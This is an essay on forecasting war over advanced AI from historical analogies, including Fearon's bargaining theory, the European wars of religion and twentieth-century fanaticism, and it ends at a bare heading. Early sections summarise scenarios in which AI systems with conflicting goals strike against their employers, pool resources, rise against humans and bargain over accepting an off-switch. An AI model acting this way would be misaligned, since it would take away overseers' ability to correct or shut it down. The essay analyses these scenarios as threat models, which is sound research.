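# Historical analogies for forecasting conflict over advanced AI

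## How past wars are used to forecast conflict over AI

Nobody has yet fought a war over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so writers who try to foresee one often reason from past wars. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is a typical example. Some scholars hold that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it, and in 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Goldstein thinks AI systems could gain power more suddenly than any human adversary has. He infers that humans and AI systems may fight for the same reason. The side losing relative power might attack while it can still win, or the rising side might expect this and strike first.

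In an argument like this, the past conflict is the source case and the possible future conflict is the target. A mechanism of escalation connects them, meaning a causal process that turns a dispute into violence or makes violence spread. Goldstein's mechanism is preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an imminent one, but writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.) The forecast can go wrong in two places. Germany may have had other reasons for fighting in 1914, in which case the source case does not contain the mechanism. Or the comparison may fail even if the history is right, because the relationship between humans and AI systems would not resemble the one between Germany and Russia.

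### Who would be fighting whom

Some forecasts concern a war between states, usually the United States and China, over who leads in AI. In these forecasts, the states compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Some writers believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries that threatening war might look attractive when either power thinks the other is about to build superintelligence. He proposes mutual restraint instead.

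Violence could also break out between citizens of the same country over whether anyone should build machines more intelligent than people, or over what humans owe AI systems, such as legal rights or protection from deletion. The past conflicts that seem to fit this case are those over religion and ideology, where the rivals live in the same towns and obey, or refuse to obey, the same government.

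The remaining target is conflict in which the AI systems themselves are a party. Goldstein restricts his analysis to systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. They would not need a state of their own. He imagines AI systems that begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money, and later set up mutual protection schemes. He also describes a civil war in which AI systems, held in something like slavery, rise against the humans around them as one ethnic group might rise against another. That war would take place within a society, but it belongs in this category because the AI systems would be fighting it themselves.

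A historical case can help forecast one risk and tell us little about another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. Two of them, falling behind and setting off a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. They find no precedent in those races for the third, which is that humans lose control of the AI.

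### What writers want from an analogy

Forecasters sometimes use past wars to estimate the probability of conflict over AI. Goldstein comes close to doing this when he cites a long track record of sudden power shifts that raised the chance of war, and lists four of them. Such a list cannot establish a probability by itself, because it omits the sudden shifts that were not followed by war.

More often, forecasters look to past wars for a mechanism that could lead to war. This requires less historical evidence, because one well-understood war can show that a process is possible and what its steps are. Forecasters must then show that the conditions the mechanism needs would exist in a conflict over AI. Even then, they have shown only how a war could start, not how likely it is.

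Writers also use historical analogies to persuade. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The name recalls the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. It also implies, without argument, that the race has a finish line, that the United States can reach it first, and that doing so is worth the risk. Rendall and colleagues dispute this, arguing that at most one party could win, that the winner need not be the United States, and that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Using a vivid comparison to persuade is legitimate, but its persuasiveness is not evidence that it forecasts accurately, and writers can easily shift from one use of an analogy to another within a page.

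### Why costly wars happen at all

Judging whether a mechanism from past wars would also operate in a conflict over AI requires a general account of how disputes turn into wars. Many writers on AI conflict take theirs from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon asks why two sides fight instead of settling. War destroys lives and wealth, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement they would reach by fighting.

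Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 15. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A prefers peace if it gets more than 45. B prefers peace if it keeps more than 25, which means A gets less than 75. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 75 to war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and a and b are A's and B's costs as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − a to p + b.

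The width of the range, 30 in the example, is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. But the costs matter relative to the prize. If the prize were worth 1,000 and each side's costs stayed at 15, the range would run from 585 to 615, only 3% of what is at stake. Many people think the stakes in AI are enormous, which would make the range a small share of them, although a nuclear war would have enormous costs too.

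The calculation also assumes that each side can hurt the other. If A were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would accept nothing less than the whole 100, and B could have peace only by surrendering. Goldstein therefore leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than humanity, and compares that situation to humans stepping on ant-hills.

Because this range exists, Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to identify what kept the two sides from settling somewhere between 45 and 75. It is not enough to say that a country expected to profit from war, that a rival was growing stronger or that no world government stood in the way. He finds two convincing answers, and a third that he thinks is logically possible but weak.

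#### Private information

The sides may fail to find a split that both prefer to war, because each knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. If A puts its chance of victory at 0.8, it will insist on at least 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65. If B puts A's chance at only 0.4, it will concede no more than 0.4 × 100 + 15 = 55. No split satisfies both, although if A's true chance is 0.6, a deal would still be better for both than war.

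The two sides cannot solve this problem just by telling each other what they know, because each also wants a good bargain and so has an incentive to misrepresent it. If A asked for less whenever B said it was ready to fight, B would always say so, and A would learn nothing. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but only because it brings a risk of war that a less determined B would avoid. A side with a hidden military advantage has another reason to keep quiet, since it may lose the advantage by revealing it.

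War can follow even when both sides agree about the odds of winning. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight, without knowing how costly war would be for B. A thinks there is an 80% chance that war would cost B 15, in which case B will concede up to 75, and a 20% chance that it would cost B only 5, in which case B will concede up to 65. A could demand 65 and be sure of getting it. Demanding 75 gives A an 80% chance of getting 75 and a 20% chance of a war worth 45 to A, for an average of 69. Since 69 is more than 65, it is rational for A to demand 75 and accept a 20% chance of war.

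An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this reasoning to states. Satellites can show roughly how much computing power a rival's data centres hold, but not which algorithms run in them. Goldstein expects the problem to be worse between humans and AI systems, because scores on capability tests do not translate into chances of victory and nobody has fought such a war. He adds that humans and AIs may read the same data differently. Fearon classes this as bounded rationality, a limit on reasoning. It is a somewhat different problem, because two sides with this limit could share every secret and still disagree.

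#### Commitment problems

In a commitment problem, both sides know the range of deals they would prefer to war but cannot settle within it, because at least one would later gain by breaking the deal and nobody could stop it. A large advantage to the attacker creates this problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first, but only 0.4 if B did. A would then attack unless it received at least 65, and B would attack unless A received no more than 55. These are the same limits as for the over-optimistic rivals above, but here neither side is mistaken. Both would be better off if they could bind themselves to a deal giving A, say, 60, but they have no way to do so. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they are more likely to narrow the range and make other obstacles harder to overcome.

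A shift in power can also lead to preventive war. If A will be stronger next year, it cannot credibly promise today that it won't demand more then, so B may choose to fight while its odds are still good. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights to avoid the peacetime terms it would have to accept once its rival had outgrown it, even if it does not expect to be attacked. The case of the American nuclear monopoly, discussed later, includes this calculation.

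The thing in dispute can itself be a source of power, as strategic territory is, so that any concession weakens the side that makes it in later disputes. Goldstein thinks this would be true of disputes between humans and AI systems over whether an AI may improve itself and whether it must accept an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI. That reason seems insufficient, since Fearon finds that such bargains fail only when even the smallest possible concession sharply changes the military odds. The two sides could compensate for a limited shift in power, so Goldstein's conclusion also depends on his claim that AI capabilities tend to arrive in leaps.

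#### Issue indivisibility

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. If A must get either 0 or 100, neither outcome falls between 45 and 75, the range both sides would prefer to war, and whoever is to get nothing would rather fight. Fearon's examples are abortion in domestic politics and which prince takes a throne, but he finds neither wholly convincing. The sides could add money or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots. A lottery that gave A the prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than the 45 and 25 they can expect from war. When leaders reject such arrangements, he suspects the reason is domestic politics more than the nature of the issue.

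Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. The lottery makes this plausible because the loser gets nothing and could still expect 25 or 45 from a war. The lottery therefore prevents war only if both sides can commit in advance to honouring the result.

The argument assumes that people will consider a trade. People who hold a sacred value refuse to exchange it for material goods. Someone who sees creating superhuman machines as a sacrilege, or as a duty, might take an offer of compensation as an insult. How far such a refusal can explain a war is an important question for analogies with religious conflict.

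### Leaders who escape the costs or misjudge them

Fearon's model treats each side as a single rational actor, though he said that irrationality and leaders who do not bear the burden of war were doubtless important. Christopher Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago, includes both in *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, published by the Modern War Institute. He lists uncertainty and unreliable promises, which correspond to Fearon's two main mechanisms, and adds unaccountable leaders, ideology and bias.

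An unaccountable leader weighs war differently from the country as a whole. Suppose the ruler of A feels only 3 of the 15 that A would lose by fighting. The least A will accept then rises from 45 to 57, which narrows the range of deals acceptable to both sides. Blattman said in an interview with E-International Relations that leaders have a private incentive for war if they think it will help them stay in power. If the ruler values that help at 20, A will accept nothing below 77, while B will still concede no more than 75. No deal is then acceptable to both sides, although one would serve both populations as well as before. Ideology works in a similar way, since people who prize glory or freedom for its own sake may knowingly accept losses that would deter others.

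Bias, or misperception, keeps leaders from seeing the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose that A's advisers are afraid to report bad news, and the ruler believes A has a 95% chance of winning. A then demands at least 80, which B will refuse. Publishing more facts about each side's AI systems would do little to correct a ruler whom nobody contradicts, even though the case resembles one of private information. Fearon himself gives a reason to take misperception seriously. If secrets about military strength often caused war, leaders should lower their own estimate of winning when an opponent stands firm, but he knew of no clear instance of this in the record of any international crisis.

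Blattman also warns against treating every grievance that precedes a war as its cause. Hatred, incompetent leaders and stockpiles of weapons are common, but prolonged violence is rare. Fearon concedes that a similar objection applies to his mechanisms. States always keep secrets and never have a world government above them, yet most of their disputes end without war. The mechanisms are useful for forecasting only when combined with estimates of quantities such as the size of a coming shift in power or the gain from striking first.

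People who reason in the same terms already disagree about those quantities in the case of AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance above 50% that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and so be free to break its earlier promises. Fearon is much more doubtful in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He expects that nuclear-armed states could still retaliate even against an opponent with AGI, because the attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack to prevent one.

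## The European wars of religion

Bargaining theory is easiest to apply when two sides are dividing something they could trade. The wars that followed the Protestant Reformation are a harder case, because many who fought in them believed the fate of souls was at stake. These wars also followed the arrival of a new information technology, the printing press.

### From Luther to Westphalia

In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar and professor, attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sin. The pope excommunicated him, but many German cities and princes sided with Luther. They belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred territories under an elected emperor, the Catholic Charles V. Charles defeated an alliance of Lutheran princes in 1547, but the victory did not last. In 1555 the two sides agreed to the Peace of Augsburg,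 under which each prince chose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory and subjects who disagreed could emigrate. The agreement left out the Calvinists, who followed the French theologian John Calvin.

Calvinism spread fastest in France and the Netherlands. Between 1562 and 1598, French Catholics fought eight wars against French Calvinists, known as Huguenots. In the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, Catholics killed thousands of Huguenots in Paris and other towns. The wars ended under Henry IV, a Protestant who had become a Catholic to secure the throne. His Edict of Nantes let Huguenots worship in specified places.

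The Thirty Years War began in 1618, when Protestant nobles in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, rebelled against their Catholic king, Ferdinand. They gave his crown to Frederick of the Palatinate, a Calvinist prince. Ferdinand, by then emperor, crushed the revolt in 1620, but the war spread across Germany and drew in Spain, Denmark, Sweden and France. It ended in 1648 with the treaties known as the Peace of Westphalia.

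Nobody counted the deaths, most of which were from disease and hunger. Historians' estimates run from about 4.5 million to 8 million for the Thirty Years War, and from 2 million to 4 million for the French wars. Curiosity Wiki's *The AI-Gutenberg Parallel*, an anonymous essay on AI, gives only the 8 million figure, the top of the range for the Thirty Years War.

### Who makes the comparison

Most writers who compare AI with this period predict upheaval but not war. Former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher repeatedly made the comparison together. In a 2019 article quoted in *The Synthesizers in Charge* (2019), they called the passage from the medieval to the modern world, when the Church lost its unity, the closest parallel to AI. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023),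 they suggested that an apparently all-knowing machine might revive "mystic religiosity" and asked what would then become of democracy.

Other writers see the wars as part of the harm that came with progress. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen says that anyone replaying history would still choose the printing press, and he favours going ahead with AI. He also insists that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a technology, so he is not offering the wars as a forecast. City Journal's *How AI Will Reshape Society* says printing helped trigger the Thirty Years War, but its first guess about AI is that it will make a few individuals enormously powerful.

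Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) is a well-known warning about AI that draws on the history of printing, but his main example of the harm is the witch hunts. *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025) relays his point that *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters, far outsold Copernicus's book on astronomy. *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) gives his example some support with a study of 553 cities that links the printing of such manuals to the spread of trials. But a witch hunt is the persecution of people who cannot fight back, and according to Shortform's guide to *Nexus*, disagreements about witchcraft generally ran within Christian sects, not between them. Harari's example is therefore evidence that a new medium can spread deadly falsehoods, but it is of little use for understanding how two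 armed camps form.

The historian Niall Ferguson has used the period to warn of violence arising from the internet rather than AI. In a 2018 interview excerpted in History News Network's *Niall Ferguson says we should be alarmed by the polarization*, he recalled that Luther expected Bible reading to bring people closer to God, but Europe got 130 years of religious conflict. He feared that online polarisation would also turn violent. In *The Doom Nexus* (2025), he dismissed Harari's alarm about AI as the product of shallow scholarship. In The Free Press in 2026, he used science fiction as a guide to AI, arguing that no earlier innovation could have replaced humans altogether.

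In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, come closest to forecasting a war of religion. They imagine that freely available AI could let small groups govern and defend themselves without a state. Some of these groups might be religious, and they would fight over the loyalty of individual users instead of land. They mention possible "conquests or crusades", but this is one of several scenarios, and they do not say how likely it is.

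In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, the editor James Poulos claims more directly that every major advance in communications has brought a round of "sacralized slaughter", and he fears that people will now see holy war as the only way to stop the machines. He quotes Meta's chief AI scientist as saying that printing caused religious conflicts but that society progressed because of it, and calls this a terrible argument for permissiveness. Poulos's historical claim is too strong. He doesn't list which advances led to which wars, and the telegraph and the telephone fit the pattern poorly.

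Several recent works describe the dispute over AI in religious language, but none bases a forecast on the wars of the sixteenth century. Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compares the split between those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it to a schism. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Marine Corps University Press, describes three "AI tribes" and a "phantasmal war" that would destroy social cohesion. McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, treats an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive as the start of a holy war, but takes the idea from the *Dune* novels. A column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador does use the old wars of religion to predict new ones, but these are between the political left and right, and the column does not mention AI.

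Writers often compare AI to printing but rarely forecast a war. Those who come close to forecasting one do not explain step by step how AI would reproduce the violence, so the explanation has to come from the history.

### Printing and rival doctrines

Before printing, a bishop who wanted to stop a heresy had to silence its preachers and find a limited number of handwritten copies. Luther's pamphlets could not be controlled this way because they sold well, so printers in one town after another copied them. By the time Charles V banned them in 1521, readers all over Germany owned them. The Council of Trent, the assembly that led the Catholic response, did not ban the printing of unapproved Bibles until 1546 (World Economic Forum, 2017). By then whole cities had changed their worship, and Lutheran princes, who had money and armies, had seized church property and formed an alliance to defend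 themselves.

*What is an Incunabulum?* argues from the timing of the Reformation that printing helped it succeed. Resentment of the Church's wealth and privileges was much older than Luther, and earlier attempts at reform had failed. The resentment therefore cannot explain why this attempt succeeded, but printing might, because it was a new way to spread the message.

The economist Jared Rubin tested this in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) by comparing European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. A simple comparison could mislead, because rich or literate cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants. Printing spread outward from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had set up his press, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to predict which cities would get a press early. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points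 more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Nobody can fully verify the method's assumption that, after adjusting for other differences between cities, distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing.

In *New Media and Competition* (2019), Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied competition among printers. They used printers' deaths, which changed the competition in a city for reasons unrelated to religion. Cities with more competition produced more Protestant writing and were more likely to adopt the Reformation in law. This fits the idea that authorities find it harder to control many competing publishers than one.

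These studies explain where Protestantism took hold, but they do not measure war, and the evidence that printing led to war is much weaker. Bohemia fought a religious war after the Church burned the reformer Jan Hus, and that war, which began in 1419, ended in 1434, some twenty years before Gutenberg's Bible. After 1555, the presses kept running in the Holy Roman Empire, yet a history textbook from Macmillan describes relative calm there while France and the Netherlands fought. Printing was neither necessary nor sufficient for religious war. It helped to create large rival communities, which could then fight or live together. In Noema's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari makes a similar point about cathedrals, where a preacher could call for charity or for war on heretics.

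AI could play the part of the press if it spread new doctrines faster than governments could answer them. The doctrines would also have to take root in lasting organisations, as Protestantism did in city councils and churches, and AI would have to help challengers more than those in power. A few companies that controlled the leading systems could restrict what those systems produced, but models that anyone can download would be harder to control. In a war over whether to build superhuman machines, however, the doctrines would be about AI itself. Europeans in the sixteenth century used the press to fight about salvation, and did not go to war over whether presses should exist. We can therefore learn little about a war over AI itself from evidence that printing spread Protestantism.

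### When compromise looks like betrayal

Someone who thinks a false religion leads people to damnation may feel he has no right to tolerate it in exchange for peace. If his ruler makes that bargain, he may see the ruler as a traitor. Militants then organise against their own side's leaders and wreck the agreement, even if most people would accept it.

In 1576 King Henry III of France, a Catholic, granted the Huguenots generous terms, and Catholics who objected formed a league to resist them. Henry later had the league's leader killed and allied himself with his Protestant heir. A friar stabbed him to death in 1589. The heir became Henry IV, and a Catholic zealot killed him too, twelve years after the Edict of Nantes.

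Modern experiments suggest that such reactions are real. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israelis and Palestinians. Among those who held the disputed issue sacred, adding a material incentive increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while a symbolic concession by the other side over its own sacred values reduced it.

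The French and German settlements nevertheless show that people with sacred values can make peace. Negotiators divided territories, churches and public offices without settling who was right about God. Henry IV changed his religion, apparently to secure the French throne. Sacred values did not make the dispute indivisible, though they gave militants a cause and made compromise dangerous for leaders who attempted it.

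For the same thing to happen over AI, enough people would have to see building it, or stopping it, as a duty that no concession could satisfy. They would also need the means to punish leaders who compromised. Some people already use language that suggests this view. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, the political strategist Steve Bannon says of AI that "we are summoning the demon". But the same article lists water, electricity and jobs among the main issues, and a government can compensate people for those.

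People with opposed doctrines can also work together. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a deep tension between Pope Leo XIV's warnings against trying to transcend human limits and Silicon Valley's hope of doing so. But when Leo presented his encyclical on AI, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic sat beside him, and the company had sought the Church's advice on the moral principles for its models.

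### Fellow believers across borders

The political scientist John Owen studies how such divisions spread between states. His *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010) examines more than two hundred cases since the early sixteenth century in which a state used force to change or preserve another country's domestic order, which in the Reformation included the established church. When a doctrine has followers in several countries, a revolt in one encourages sympathisers and alarms opponents in the others. A ruler may intervene to keep the revolt from spreading to his own subjects, or to put a friendly party in power in the neighbouring country. His rivals then have a reason to support the other party. Each intervention makes people everywhere more inclined to take sides by doctrine.

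The French wars fit this account well. Spain paid the Catholic League, while Elizabeth I of England sent troops to help the Huguenots in 1562. But Elizabeth also took the port of Le Havre, hoping to exchange it for Calais, which England had recently lost. When the French made peace the next year, Catholics and Huguenots marched together to drive her soldiers out.

The pattern is less clear in the Thirty Years War. An article in Providence (2019), a journal of Christianity and foreign policy, cites the interventions by Denmark, Sweden and France as evidence that religion was the main strategic concern. Yet Frederick got little help from fellow Protestants after he accepted the Bohemian crown. Most Protestant German princes kept their distance because he had joined rebels against a lawful ruler. The Lutheran elector of Saxony fought for the Catholic emperor and received territory as a pledge.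 Later, Catholic France, governed by a cardinal, paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs, the family of the emperor and the king of Spain. Shared faith gave rulers possible allies and a justification for intervening, but whether they intervened depended heavily on what else they stood to gain.

A dispute over AI would spread in this way only if its factions had followers in several countries and a real chance of taking power in at least one. Governments would also have to see a foreign faction's success as a threat at home or a chance to gain an ally. Today's camps are far from meeting these conditions. Neither those who expect doom nor those who want acceleration have anything comparable to the Huguenot nobles who could raise cavalry. *AI as a psychosocial singularity* calls the two camps denominations of one religion, since both believe that AI will bring unprecedented change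 soon.

### Faith or dynastic power

The mixed alliances contribute to a long dispute over whether these were wars of religion at all. In *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009), the theologian William Cavanaugh argues that they were not, in the usual sense of the term. He lists many cases in which Catholics fought each other or fought alongside Protestants. He also argues that historians cannot separate religious from political motives in a society that did not separate them. In his view, the familiar story that the modern state finally restrained religious fanatics serves mainly to justify the state.

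In *The Thirty Years War: Europe's Tragedy* (2009), the historian Peter Wilson treats the war chiefly as a struggle over the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, in which religion was one of the issues. Militants who saw the conflict as a holy war were a minority on both sides, and people at the time usually spoke of imperial, Bavarian or Swedish troops rather than Catholic or Protestant ones.

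The political scientist Daniel Philpott gives ideas more weight. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Ideas Rule the World* summarises his argument that religious ideas helped produce the order that emerged in 1648, which the growth of state power cannot explain by itself. In 1629, with the war going his way, Ferdinand ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552, which alienated Lutheran princes who had stayed loyal to him. This also counts against a purely political reading, because a ruler who cared only about power would probably have been more careful, although the lands were valuable as well as sacred.

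Cavanaugh's list shows that faith did not determine who fought whom, but the wars may still have depended on the Reformation, which gave existing rivals something new to fight about and followers who cared about it. A similar split over AI would probably be most dangerous where it coincided with an existing rivalry, such as one between regions or between two great powers.

Many places with the same doctrines and printed books never went to war over religion. Transylvania's assembly allowed competing preachers in 1568, and in 1573 the nobles of Poland-Lithuania, who belonged to several churches, promised one another not to shed blood over religion. Benjamin Kaplan, in *Divided by Faith* (2007), describes more local arrangements. Dutch Catholics worshipped in houses that did not look like churches from the street, some German towns let dissenters walk to services outside the walls, and in other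 places two confessions used the same building at different hours. Few of these people believed in toleration as a principle, and the arrangements were often unequal and tense. But they show that religious division did not inevitably lead to war, which a forecast based only on France and Bohemia would miss.

### Why truces failed

Several of the peace agreements between the eight French wars collapsed quickly. The Huguenots were a minority and had to disarm before they could know whether the king would protect them, and the crown could not be sure that they would stay disarmed. In 1567 a Spanish army marched past France's eastern border on its way to the Netherlands. Huguenot leaders feared that the king would use the opportunity to crush them, so they tried to seize him first and set off the second war. The peace that ended it lasted about six months.

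The massacre of 1572 began in similar circumstances. Huguenot nobles had come to Paris for a wedding meant to seal the latest peace, and someone shot and wounded their leader, Admiral Coligny. The king's council, apparently afraid that the Huguenots would take revenge, decided to kill their leaders first, and crowds then killed many more. Here the commitment problem came from the advantage of striking first.

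The Edict of Nantes lasted longer partly because the Huguenots did not have to rely on the king's word. A royal grant let them keep dozens of fortified towns, with garrisons that the crown helped pay for. Louis XIII's army took their main stronghold, La Rochelle, in 1628, and the next year they lost the right to hold the others. They kept their freedom of worship until Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, by which time they had little means of resisting.

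The Peace of Augsburg does not fit the pattern so easily. It held for more than sixty years, although neither side trusted the other much. It gradually broke down over questions it had left vague or excluded, such as who owned the land of a bishop who turned Protestant and what rights Calvinists had.

The French truces fit Goldstein's argument about humans and AI systems better than most wars between states do, because one party had to live under the other's power after making peace. The same problem would arise over AI only if disarming left one party exposed, with no outside guarantor and no equivalent of the fortified towns. Two governments that agreed to stop training more powerful systems would face a version of it if either could restart in secret and gain a decisive lead before the other noticed. If inspectors could detect a restart in time, the French precedent would apply much less.

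### What Westphalia settled

Writers who draw lessons from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 often say that Europe ended its religious wars by letting every state run its own affairs. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie rely on this conventional account when they trace the sovereign nation-state to Westphalia and then wonder whether it suits the age of AI. In *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, the political scientist Sebastian Schmidt (2011) shows that this account is recent. Scholars of international relations once associated the peace with several ideas, including the beginnings of collective security. "Westphalian" became shorthand for sovereignty, territory and non-intervention only from the late 1960s.

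The Westphalian treaties limited princes' power over religion. Augsburg had let a prince impose his faith on his subjects, but Westphalia made 1624 the standard year. In most of the Empire, whichever church had held property or worshipped publicly in a place that year could continue, even if the ruler later converted. The treaties also recognised Calvinism. When a religious question came before the Empire's assembly, Catholics and Protestants met separately and had to reach an agreement, so the majority could not outvote the minority. France and Sweden became guarantors of the settlement, with a right to intervene if someone broke it.

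These rules addressed specific weaknesses in the earlier peace. A fixed date gave courts something they could check, separate voting protected the weaker side, and outside guarantors meant that side did not have to trust the emperor alone. The rules did not require anyone to agree about doctrine or to separate church from state. Exhaustion after thirty years of war surely helped too, so the same rules might not have been acceptable in 1618.

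An agreement over AI could copy some of these features, for example with a verifiable limit on computing power and third parties authorised to enforce it. The basic bargain is harder to copy. A Catholic prince could leave a Lutheran neighbour alone because heresy across the border did not necessarily endanger his own people. But someone who believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone cannot accept a settlement that lets each country choose for itself.

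## Nazism, communism and religious fanaticism since 1800

Neighbours with opposed doctrines often lived together peacefully during the Reformation, so the content of a doctrine alone cannot explain religious war. How people hold their beliefs may matter more. David Althaus and colleagues argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) that a similar mindset lay behind Nazism, the communism of Stalin and Mao, and violent religious movements. They think this mindset would be even more dangerous in people who controlled advanced AI.

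Althaus and colleagues define fanaticism by three traits, which they call the fanatical triad. Fanatics are certain that they have the truth, usually from a book, party or leader they consider infallible. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them". They are willing to use any means to win, including mass murder. Each trait comes in degrees, and Althaus and colleagues think the danger is greatest when all three are strong. Someone with Nazi beliefs but no certainty might still change his mind. Strong convictions alone do not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King had them, but he was open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

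Because the definition of fanaticism includes a readiness for violence, the triad is useful for forecasting only if observers can recognise it before the killing starts. Althaus and colleagues think observers could have recognised it in several of the worst dictators. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906.

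### Counting the deaths

Althaus and colleagues list 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths, for a total of 266 million. The ten deadliest account for 181 million. Althaus and colleagues consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the regimes of Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they split into three entries. The two exceptions are the First World War and the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed.

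They then sorted the deaths by the type of actor responsible. This part of the analysis covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which reduces the total from 266 million to 253 million. They attributed 174 million of these deaths (69%) to fanatics and 40 million to non-fanatical actors. The remaining deaths, about 39 million, fall into neither group, presumably because the motives were mixed.

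All such totals are rough. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard 2022) gives a range of 80 million to 200 million deaths in mass killings since 1900 alone. The totals also depend on which famines researchers count. Althaus and colleagues leave out the famines in British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million) because they judge those deaths unintended. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, which they think Stalin deliberately made worse. Adding the Indian famines as non-fanatical and Mao's famine as fanatical would lower the fanatical share only from 69% to about 66%.

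Judgements about motive matter much more. Althaus and colleagues classified the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that they are not historians and are unsure about many of them. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, for example, the army and allied militias killed at least half a million people they accused of communism. Researchers could call this either fanatical anti-communism or a seizure of power by generals. Althaus and colleagues even see forms of fanaticism, namely nationalism and colonial racism, in their two exceptions. If the category is that broad, it is hard to think of a mass killing that would count against their thesis.

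Leader Maynard also thinks ideology matters, but he argues that mass killing depends less on extraordinary hatreds or utopian goals than on radical versions of ordinary ideas about national security. One of his cases is the bombing of German and Japanese cities by the Allied democracies. If he is right, someone who watches only for fanatics will overlook some dangerous governments.

Fanaticism is also hard to separate from dictatorship. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost all of private life, caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths that Althaus and colleagues attribute to fanatics. They reply that the ideology came first, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their beliefs long before they took power. But ideology cannot explain why these men succeeded when they did. The Nazis and Communists together won 13% of the German vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933. The economy collapsed between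 those elections, whereas *Mein Kampf* was in print throughout. The Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists took power after wars had wrecked the existing state. Althaus and colleagues accept that instability makes fanatical ideologies more attractive, but their percentages do not measure how much instability and ideology each contributed.

Althaus and colleagues also start their list from atrocities, so it cannot show how often fanatical movements commit them. They estimate, mainly from surveys about support for ideological violence, that 500 million to a billion people today are fanatics. Nearly all of these people will never kill anyone. After the Second World War, the French Communist Party revered Stalin and won about a quarter of the vote, but it did not start a civil war. North Korea is one of only three authoritarian states that Althaus and colleagues consider clearly fanatical, and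 it has not invaded South Korea again since the 1953 armistice. To forecast violence from fanaticism, one would need to know what share of fanatical movements turned to mass killing.

Many of the deaths occurred outside war. In the Great Purge, for example, Stalin's police executed hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens. Such cases are better evidence of what fanatics do once they hold power than of how wars begin.

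### The Taiping Rebellion and the Second World War

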